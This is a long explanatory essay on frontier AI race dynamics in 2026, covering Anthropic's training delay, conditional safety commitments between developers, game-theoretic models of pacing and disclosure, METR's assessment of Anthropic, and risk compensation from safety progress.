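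The waiting period may matter more, because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. The group predicts that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. If such a rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which is a generous assumption, the delays would grow to about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

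All these estimates are medians of wide distributions from a model of events nobody has yet experienced. They also measure only time, and if Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to make the next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. Still, even the longest of these delays is well short of the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

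### How other developers responded

Amodei's September essay quickly won support. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment to outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, also backed the essay. Goertzel recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, backed it more cautiously and that the White House pushed back.

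Altman's promise is the best example in this episode of one company's restraint spreading to another, because he made it within days in response to a specific commitment. But admitting evaluators is fairly easy to match. Evaluators might slow a company down if they found serious problems, but admitting them does not in itself do so. The promise is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would match a six-week delay.

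OpenAI had interrupted its training before Amodei published either essay. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause. Heath reported a pause in August, and Lotz, linking to OpenAI's essay of November 30, dates a delay in training its most powerful models to September. These accounts may describe one long interruption or several, but all give a security failure at OpenAI as the reason.

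Employees were pushing in the same direction. Axios reported that OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and that one of them, Leo Gao, said developers had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Amodei borrowed the petition's phrase for his essays, so he may have been following industry opinion as much as leading it.

Agreement on the principle did not produce a common plan. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. It stressed how hard it would be to get every leading developer to agree. OpenAI's November essay both proposed limits and praised competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

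### Does slowing down hand the lead to the less careful?

Critics of unilateral restraint usually argue that when a careful developer slows down, it loses its lead, which gives a less careful developer more influence over the technology and raises the total risk. Each step needs its own evidence, because the argument fails if any step is wrong.

Anthropic itself said earlier in 2026 that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing, as quoted in Downes's commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

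But a company that postpones one training run does not fall behind by the full length of the delay, since its researchers can keep improving their methods and may train a better model when they start. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days supports this, although it concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive rather than Anthropic's position in the race. A developer that stopped all its research for six weeks would fall much further behind. A company can also catch up later. Four years after Anthropic held Claude back, Karpf described the company as beating OpenAI at its own game. Anthropic therefore survived the earlier delay, though the delay may still have set it back.

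The objection that slowing down alone gives influence to less careful developers depends on who moves ahead. If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, the objection requires OpenAI to be the more reckless company. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that it is, but Amodei warns against treating the incident as one company's failure, since similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Whether Chinese developers catch up depends on the length of the delay. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would probably leave them ahead, while a pause of several years would not.

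A developer that loses first place still has some influence. Amodei believes that a careful company can pull others toward better practices more effectively when it leads, but concedes that it can also do so from behind. Mowshowitz uses this concession against Anthropic's strategy, arguing that a company that can set an example from second place has less reason to race for first and drive everyone else to go faster.

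Even if a delay helps a careless rival gain ground, it does not necessarily raise the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger depends only on who builds a critical system first. A careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to do so, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful lab is first and 20 percent if the careless one is. The overall risk is then 15 percent. If a delay lowers the careful lab's chance of being first to 45 percent and achieves nothing else, the overall risk rises to 15.5 percent. But if the careful lab uses the time to cut its own risk below about 8.9 percent, the overall risk falls below the original 15 percent.

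The objection to slowing down alone is therefore strongest when a developer has a narrow lead over a much more reckless closest rival and takes a long pause that researchers learn little from. It is weaker when the delay is short and has a definite purpose. In the racing experiment, a rival's safe move was usually followed by safer play, which is weak evidence against the fear that competitors will automatically exploit restraint.

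Restraint could also reduce risk by persuading others. Lifland and his colleagues want American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. On this view, a company or country that gives nothing up struggles to convince others that it believes its own warnings.

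Amodei makes a similar argument on a smaller scale. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it believes in the laws he is asking Congress to pass. He also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed soon after his September essay, advocated steps similar to the evaluators Anthropic had committed to. Given the timing, Anthropic's example may have influenced the accord, but the Hugging Face incident had alarmed both officials and companies and could explain much of the change on its own.

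As of early December 2026, Anthropic's delay has not ended, and its competitors have had only days to react publicly. It is not yet known whether customers will leave, whether Congress will act, or whether Anthropic will keep to its 14-day wait when a competitor pulls ahead. Another developer adopting its own waiting period would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence than another pause in training, which could just as easily follow a security failure.

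## Safety promises that depend on rivals, and what rivals can see

A developer that fears losing ground by slowing down alone can promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do. Suppose two developers each promise to test every new model for three months before using it, provided the other does the same. If one skips the tests, it gains ground only until the other notices and skips them too. After that, the first developer's lead stops growing and both are in more danger. A developer that expects its rival to respond quickly therefore has much less reason to cheat.

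The same arrangement can also collapse when nobody has cheated. If a false rumour convinces one developer that its rival has stopped testing, that developer stops its own testing. The rival sees that it really has stopped, and does the same. Neither developer then tests its models, even though both have acted within their promises.

Uncertainty about a rival's progress has encouraged risk-taking before. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) write that the American government put developing nuclear weapons ahead of safety during the Second World War partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. The Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

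### A race against a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) works out when two profit-seeking firms can keep each other to a safe pace. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a shared risk of a disaster that would end all their profits, and this risk never falls as the gap between that firm and the threshold grows. Even after a pause begins, models already above the threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up.

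Each firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability advances, with α larger than β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may run some distance past the threshold, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level race below the threshold and advance at speed g once they are on it. They pause if they are a little above it. If they are far above it they race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety.

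Pacing is thus conditional restraint. The leader can wait because it expects its rival to hold back too once the two are level.

### When pacing pays both firms more

Take two firms that are level and exactly on the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and they face no danger. For each unit of current profit, the future is then worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, but a disaster may end them. The effective hazard, λ, converts the changing danger along the racing path into one constant rate of disaster that would reduce the firms' value by the same amount. Racing is then worth

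R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing pays at least as much as racing when the bottom of its fraction is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both firms get by racing. The left-hand side is the rate at which racing puts all of those profits at risk.

A firm that slows down while its rival races needs a stronger reason. It gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. When both firms slow down, each gets (1 − g)β of this back, because its rival takes business from it more slowly. A firm that slows down alone gets nothing back, so its restraint pays only if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

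| Effective hazard | Is mutual racing an equilibrium? | Is the pacing strategy an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

In the middle region, both firms are better off if both pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. A credible conditional promise can help most here because it changes what the firms expect of each other.

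Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the example falls in the middle region. Pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing about 0.345, so pacing is about 16 percent more valuable.

Suppose one firm is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 units of capability behind. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.345. If it keeps to the threshold until the rival catches up, and the rival then races, the leader has to race too and gets 0.340. By the same formulas, the leader gets about 0.370 if the rival also keeps to the threshold after catching up. The leader therefore risks 1.5 percent of its value for a possible gain of 7 percent, and should slow down if it thinks the rival has more than about a 17 percent chance of reciprocating.

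Nobody has fitted these parameters to real AI companies, so the example shows only how the incentives work. Pacing becomes easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, when the danger is greater and when firms care more about the distant future. It would also be easier if firms counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, which the model leaves out.

Conditional promises fail in this model if the firms believe the danger is low. Permanent pacing from the threshold is then not an equilibrium, and if the firms also discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only outcome. Promises can also come too late, because firms already far above the threshold prefer to keep racing.

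The model has only two firms. With more firms, each promise has to depend on what several rivals do, and a single developer that refuses to take part could release all the others from their promises.

### What a false alarm costs

Firms can also sustain pacing with a harsher promise, which game theorists call a grim trigger. Both firms pace as long as neither has ever departed from the agreed path, and after any departure they race forever. In the example, a false alarm would then reduce each firm's value from 0.40 to 0.345, or by about 14 percent. The change is much worse for everyone else, because an endless race carries the firms further above the threshold and makes an eventual disaster certain. The firms can tolerate this prospect because they discount the distant future.

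Firms recover from mistakes more easily under the ordinary pacing strategy, because it depends only on where they stand now. A firm that wrongly believes it has fallen behind races until it finds that it is ahead, then waits for its rival. Both may spend some time above the threshold, but they return to a safe pace unless they have gone too far.

With these profits, and if developers observe each other's actions immediately, the forgiving strategy can sustain permanent pacing under the same condition on the effective hazard as the grim trigger. Permanent retaliation therefore doesn't make pacing possible in any more cases, and it makes a mistake far more damaging. This suggests that a safety promise should release a developer only until it has caught up, then bind it again.

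### Hidden progress

Developers often use a model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay by assuming that each firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a fixed lag, L. A firm that breaks its promise can therefore race unseen for that long and gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. The rival cannot close this gap, because both firms then race at the same top speed.

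In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Suppose the hazard in the example is a constant 0.9 whenever capabilities exceed the threshold. With immediate detection, cheating is worth 0.345, well below the 0.40 from pacing. With a lag of about 0.6 units of time, cheating is worth 0.40 too, and with any longer lag pacing breaks down. (One unit is the time in which two racing firms would multiply their profits by about 2.7.)

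The lag matters less outside the middle region. If the danger is low, the firms will not pace, no matter how quickly they can see each other's progress. If the danger is high enough, pacing can last whatever the lag, because a firm is better off slowing down even if its rival races.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest placing an evaluator inside the company, such as someone from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems and their risks.

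### The clauses companies have written

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also promises to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective (presumably than the rival's).

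Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revised framework objected to this clause. In 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. According to AiNews, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on its models and makes recommendations to the leadership.

A release is public, so OpenAI is unlikely to be wrong about whether one has happened, though it could misjudge the rival's safeguards. But the clause does not cover a rival that uses a dangerous model only internally. OpenAI's promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk limits the damage from a false alarm. It also makes the clause a weaker deterrent, since OpenAI's response would add little danger for a reckless rival to fear. That rival might still lose some customers it had won by being less strict.

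Two developers with clauses like OpenAI's should not be able to take turns loosening their safeguards, because they cannot each remain more protective than the other. But this depends on both measuring safeguards the same way. If each gives more weight to the safeguards it is good at, each could sincerely believe it was still the more careful one, and both could keep loosening.

Anthropic's original promise did not depend on rivals. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

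Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". This means Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

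| Situation | What Anthropic must be able to show | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All close competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
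| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

Anthropic decides which situation applies, and admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its "best judgment". Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, interprets it where the text is unclear.

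A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that makes further acceleration likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a stock market filing on November 10 that the threshold had been met, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet it. The clauses about highly capable models could therefore start to matter soon.

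The appendix leaves out the most dangerous case, where a competitor is both close behind and careless. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to delay, although its original pledge would have required a pause if its own protections were inadequate. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). It did so in November, when Amodei announced the delay to its next model. But rivals cannot rely on Anthropic to pause when it has no obligation to.

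The companies also treat uncertainty about rivals differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has changed the situation, so a vague rumour should not be enough for it to loosen them. Anthropic has to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it has no duty to delay if it cannot tell what they are doing. A competitor that wanted to hold Anthropic to a delay would have to show that it was itself either far behind or careful, which gives competitors that fear the race a reason to be open.

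Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations across the field adopted comparable ones. The company did not specify what event would release it or who would decide that the event had happened. Such a vague condition can hardly deter rivals, because they cannot tell what conduct would trigger it. Semafor reported in 2026 that the heads of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

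Anthropic is working on proposals of that kind. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company thinks rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough without measures that address the pace of research.

### Can it be safer to know less about a rival?

All these clauses work better if developers can see what the others are doing. But in their 2016 model of a race between AI teams, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

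In their model, as Emery and colleagues describe it, every team starts with some level of capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. The team with the highest remaining performance wins, however small its lead. Its technology works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

A simple case shows how knowledge can do harm. Two teams are so hostile that each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. Their capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and they can choose any safety level from 0 to 1. Solving the model for this case gives the following risks:

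| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has little to gain by reducing safety. If it lowers its safety from 100 to 90 percent, its chance of winning rises only from 50 to about 55 percent, which does not make up for the added risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team realizes that it can win only by taking risks, and a strong team cannot be sure that its rival is weak. Each team then puts half its capability into safety.

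When both capabilities are public, the weaker team gives up all safety for a chance to win. The stronger team keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. If it is 0.2 ahead, it must cut its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent risk of disaster. If it is at least 1 ahead, it can be completely safe. Publicity is therefore harmful when it reveals a small lead, but a large enough lead makes it harmless or even helpful.

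Emery and colleagues object that a tiny lead does not guarantee victory in a real technology race, because unpredictable breakthroughs also matter. They therefore let the weaker of two competitors win some of the time. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are extremely decisive. When chance plays a larger part, cutting corners brings less reward, and public knowledge is often safer. Competitors who know where they stand then invest more in safety, except when they are close in capability. Those who know only their own capability keep taking risks because their rival might be close.

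They also drop the assumption that only the winner's carelessness is dangerous. The race generally becomes more dangerous as more of the overall risk depends on the loser, regardless of what the competitors know. Losers tend to start with less capability and take fewer safety precautions, and each side is tempted to leave the costly safety work to the other.

In these models, each competitor chooses its safety level once and cannot change it after seeing what a rival does. What competitors know can affect that choice, but it cannot help them enforce a promise. A disclosure that would make a single contest more dangerous can still help developers who expect to keep watching each other for years, as in Fudenberg and Koh's game. Each developer knows that the other will notice if it speeds up.

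Which situation better describes AI may change over time. While progress comes in steps, developers have many chances to respond to each other. But if one developer thinks the next model will decide the race, the threat of a later response no longer deters it, and learning that a rival is close may only make it hurry.

### Publishing the research itself

Gan, whose model of competing labs appeared earlier, considers a much more radical form of openness, in which every lab publishes all its findings about AI capabilities as soon as it makes them. In Gan's model, this removes the race.

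Every discovery helps a lab's rivals as much as the lab itself, so no lab can get ahead, and faster research no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also moves the frontier for everyone, so a lab has to weigh all the danger its work adds instead of only part of it.

Full publication makes the labs much more willing to wait. In the baseline race, a lab accepts an extra month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. That threshold would be 0.75 points if speed no longer affected the prize but the labs still worked separately. With full publication it is 0.25 points, the same as under a common rule, so the labs slow down as much as they would under that rule and the risk of catastrophe falls to the same 6 percent.

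Gan stresses that real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start for as long as it waits. Research that a lab never publishes gives it a private advantage, and foreign rivals can use what domestic labs reveal. The model also covers only the danger that one of the labs loses control of its AI, not the danger that people use published methods to do harm. The 6 percent figure therefore does not support publishing the most dangerous research today.

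A lab that published everything while its rivals kept their secrets would not achieve this result either. It would help its rivals build more capable models faster and get nothing in return.

### Capability levels, methods and compliance

These models seem to contradict each other partly because "openness" covers different kinds of information. A developer can disclose how capable its AI systems are, how it made them, or whether it is keeping its safety promises.

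News about capability levels shortens the time in which a rival could build a hidden lead, so it helps developers who want to pace each other. The same news can make them race harder if they learn they are almost level and believe a small lead will decide the outcome. The leading AI developers already know from each other's released models that they are close, but they do not know how far ahead the unreleased models are.

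Publishing the details of a successful training technique helps a rival go faster, whatever the rival intends to do about safety. Publication removes the incentive to race only if all developers publish everything immediately, and companies that compete for customers are unlikely to do that voluntarily.

A conditional promise depends most on information about compliance. If rivals know that a developer has stopped a training run or completed its safety tests, they can respond without learning how its models work. But information about compliance is difficult to separate from the other kinds of information. For example, an evaluator who confirms that a company has kept to an agreed speed also reveals roughly how fast it is going.

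### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to make this separation in practice in autumn 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

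METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and its stated reason for these redactions was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and explain whether its findings depended on that material.

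The public version gave rivals an estimate of Anthropic's speed but omitted much of the evidence behind it. This protects Anthropic's methods, as the company intended, but the estimate alone may encourage a race. Even without knowing Anthropic's techniques, a competitor now has good reason to believe that using AI to do AI research works, and that it may fall behind if it does not do the same. AP (2026) reported the finding to the general public on the day METR released it.

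Zinner notes that the missing material included forecasts of how future models would perform. These would also have helped other developers decide when to slow down. Suppose a developer adopted Anthropic's own clause and promised to delay while it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a highly capable model. It would need such forecasts to know whether the promise applied. Anthropic's redactions may have prevented a rival from speeding up, but they would also make it harder for a rival to be confident that it could safely delay.

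Anthropic also has commercial reasons to protect a lead, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to share and how much was merely valuable to the company. An evaluator that sees everything and publishes a verdict solves part of this problem, but readers still have to trust its interpretation, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on highly capable models. The reviewer must assess whether the redactions are reasonably balanced against the public interest.

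METR's work has already exposed one disagreement about compliance. Anthropic indicated in its August risk report that AI progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that its threshold requires. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

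METR's review, published on November 5, covers models that existed on July 15. That gap of almost four months gives a rough idea of how long the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model might be in practice. If the leading American companies are as close as Amodei believes, a developer could gain or lose the lead in that time before its rivals read about it.

Secrecy causes only part of this delay. Zinner found that Anthropic had added an admission to its stock market filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Evaluators inside the company can shorten the wait between discovery and publication, but they may have to rely on the same late measurements.

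## Safety progress that makes faster development attractive

Progress in safety can lead developers to take more risk, even if they keep all their safety promises, because it makes faster development more attractive. Suppose researchers find a reliable way to stop AI agents from breaking into other computer systems. A developer that had kept its strongest agents in the laboratory for fear of break-ins can now release them, and a rival may start training its next generation sooner. Each agent is safer than before, but more agents are in use, and they can do more. Economists use the term risk compensation for cases where people take more risk because a safeguard has made each risky act less dangerous.

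### Seat belts and racing drivers

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of American car safety rules. From the late 1960s, the federal government required seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that give way in a crash. Engineering studies implied that about 20 percent more people would die on the roads each year without these devices. Peltzman found no such effect in the accident statistics and concluded that drivers had offset almost all of the benefit by driving more dangerously. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants were dying but more pedestrians were.

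Peltzman's nearly complete offset looks like an extreme result, since later research mostly found a much smaller effect. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) writes that many studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no compensation. Cohen and Einav (2003), for example, studied American seat belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government's road safety agency had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless.

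Trammell, an economist, still thinks the idea shouldn't be dismissed. Drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer, so a study of the first few years could miss their response. He also repeats a well-known thought experiment in which a metal spike on the steering wheel points at the driver's chest, which would obviously make people drive more carefully. This shows that a huge change in danger must affect behaviour, but not that a seat belt affects it much.

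The best evidence for strong risk compensation comes from motor racing. Pope and Tollison (2010) found that accidents per race increased after NASCAR, the American stock car series, required drivers to wear head and neck restraints. Serious injuries to drivers still nearly disappeared, so the drivers' response, though large, did not cancel the benefit to them.

Trammell suggests that racing drivers respond more to safety improvements than ordinary motorists do because they gain more from speed. Driving slightly faster can win a race, while on an ordinary trip it saves a few minutes. AI developers are more like racing drivers in this respect, but an AI accident could kill all the competitors, which a racing crash usually doesn't.

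### Risk per step and number of steps

A rough formula separates a safeguard's direct effect from the response to it:

total risk ≈ risk per step × number of steps

A step could be training a more capable model, releasing it, or letting AI agents do a new kind of work without supervision. Suppose a developer plans 10 steps, each with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, so the total is about 10 percent. (Adding up the risks slightly overstates the total, since only one catastrophe can happen.) A new safeguard then halves the risk per step to 0.5 percent:

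| Steps the developer now takes | Total risk | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 14 | 7% | 40% |
| 20 | 10% | 100% |
| 26 | 13% | 160% |

The safeguard backfires if the number of steps grows by a larger factor than the risk per step shrinks. At 14 steps, the extra steps cancel only part of the safeguard's benefit, so it is still worth having, but at 26 steps the total risk is higher than it would be without the safeguard.

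Extra steps therefore cancel out a weak safeguard much more easily than a strong one. If a safeguard removes a tenth of the risk per step, going from 10 steps to 12 raises total risk above its original level. If it removes nine tenths, the developer would have to take more than 100 steps to exceed that level.

Larger steps have the same effect as more steps. A developer that relies on the new safeguard might train a model that would carry a 3 percent risk without it, instead of one that would carry a 1 percent risk. Even if the safeguard halves the risk of the more dangerous model, the remaining 1.5 percent is higher than the original 1 percent.

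The developer decides how many steps to take based on how much it believes the safeguard reduces the risk. If it takes 20 steps because it thinks the safeguard has halved the risk, but the safeguard has removed only a tenth of it, the total risk rises to 18 percent. One reader of Trammell's essay concluded that when people overrate a safety project, it is worth spending time telling them so.

### A single developer can give back more than it gains

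Trammell uses a deliberately simple model to find out when the loss exceeds 100 percent. One lab, with no competitors, decides how capable to make its AI after other people have done some amount of safety work. It maximizes

expected benefit = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

C is how far the lab's capability exceeds the perfectly safe level, and S is the amount of safety work. The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, which falls as capability grows, but more slowly with more safety work. The second factor is what the lab gets if the world survives. A catastrophe has a value of zero, and k is the value of life without any risky AI.

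If S is greater than k, the lab's best choice is C = S − k. If S is smaller, its best choice is to stay at the perfectly safe level. In the following table, k is 1, and the last column shows the case where capability above 1 is impossible or useless.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen without a limit | Risk without a limit | Risk if capability cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
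| 1.25 | 0.25 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 22% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 10% |

Without a limit, every improvement in safety makes a catastrophe more likely, because the lab uses it to pursue more capability. This choice is rational by the lab's own standards, since its expected benefit roughly quadruples between the first row and the last. People who share the danger but little of the benefit could reasonably prefer the first row.

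Trammell shows that this pattern holds for a wider family of risk curves under two conditions. The lab must consider life without the risky AI better than a catastrophe, as most people do, and it must be holding its AI well below the level it would choose if safety were no concern. When the second condition fails, the lab has little room to speed up, so further safety work reduces the risk, as in the lower half of the last column.

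Aircraft have been through both stages. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so very few people would die in crashes. Making planes safe enough to use therefore increased the number of crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers have almost nothing to gain from a pilot who flies recklessly.

Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most cases. The second condition often fails. People also take time to respond, and until they do, the safeguard protects them fully. This delay also makes the response hard to measure. A safety researcher who sees no change in a lab's plans a month after publishing a paper has learned very little about what the lab will do in two years.

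### How competition changes the choice

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) adds competition between companies. It starts with a puzzling hypothetical in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems act as people intend. Every company learns how to use it, but several years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

In the model, which Trager and Bova developed with Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, a curve shows the best performance companies can reach at each level of safety. If nothing goes wrong, a company that accepts more risk gets a better product, which helps it beat competitors. The discovery shifts the curve outward, so companies could become safer at the same performance or perform better at the same level of safety. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built the app with Trager, explains that competition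 pushes companies toward performance, which can use up the whole potential gain in safety.

A simpler contest than the one in the app shows why rivals matter so much. Suppose two companies compete for a fixed prize and consider losing as bad as a catastrophe. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance. Only the winner deploys its system, and the risk from that system follows Trammell's formula. Each company's best choice is then to set its performance at half of S. If safety work doubles, each company doubles its performance, and the risk remains 39 percent. With three companies, the risk is 49 percent, however much safety improves. A company without rivals would win the prize anyway, so it would have no reason to take any risk.

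In the safety-performance model, too, the loss shrinks once companies reach a level of performance they can't raise at a reasonable cost. From there on, safety improvements reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation points out that safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, since reckless companies are already at their performance limit. Companies that have been holding back have room to speed up, and only the largest safety discoveries are sure to leave them safer.

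Total risk can even rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The rise requires a discovery that works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety discovery might also raise the limit on performance by encouraging new technology. In that case, Modeling Cooperation expects some compensation, though probably less than among companies far from their limit.

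All these models assume that a developer weighs safety against what it could otherwise achieve. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* accepts this assumption for some situations but not others, because the loss of usefulness may not be the main factor in whether a safety measure is politically feasible. If managers reject a safeguard because of a dispute inside the company, reducing the usefulness it sacrifices may not change much, and the risk compensation that the models predict may not occur either.

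### Training from human feedback as an example

Trammell proposes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a real case from AI. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes AI more reliable, so it may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would have.

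The order of events fits Trammell's suggestion, since OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, whose release set off a rush of competing products. But human feedback also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell, so a company that gave no thought to danger would have released them too. Trammell distinguishes his suggestion from the possibility that human feedback helped labs build more capable systems.

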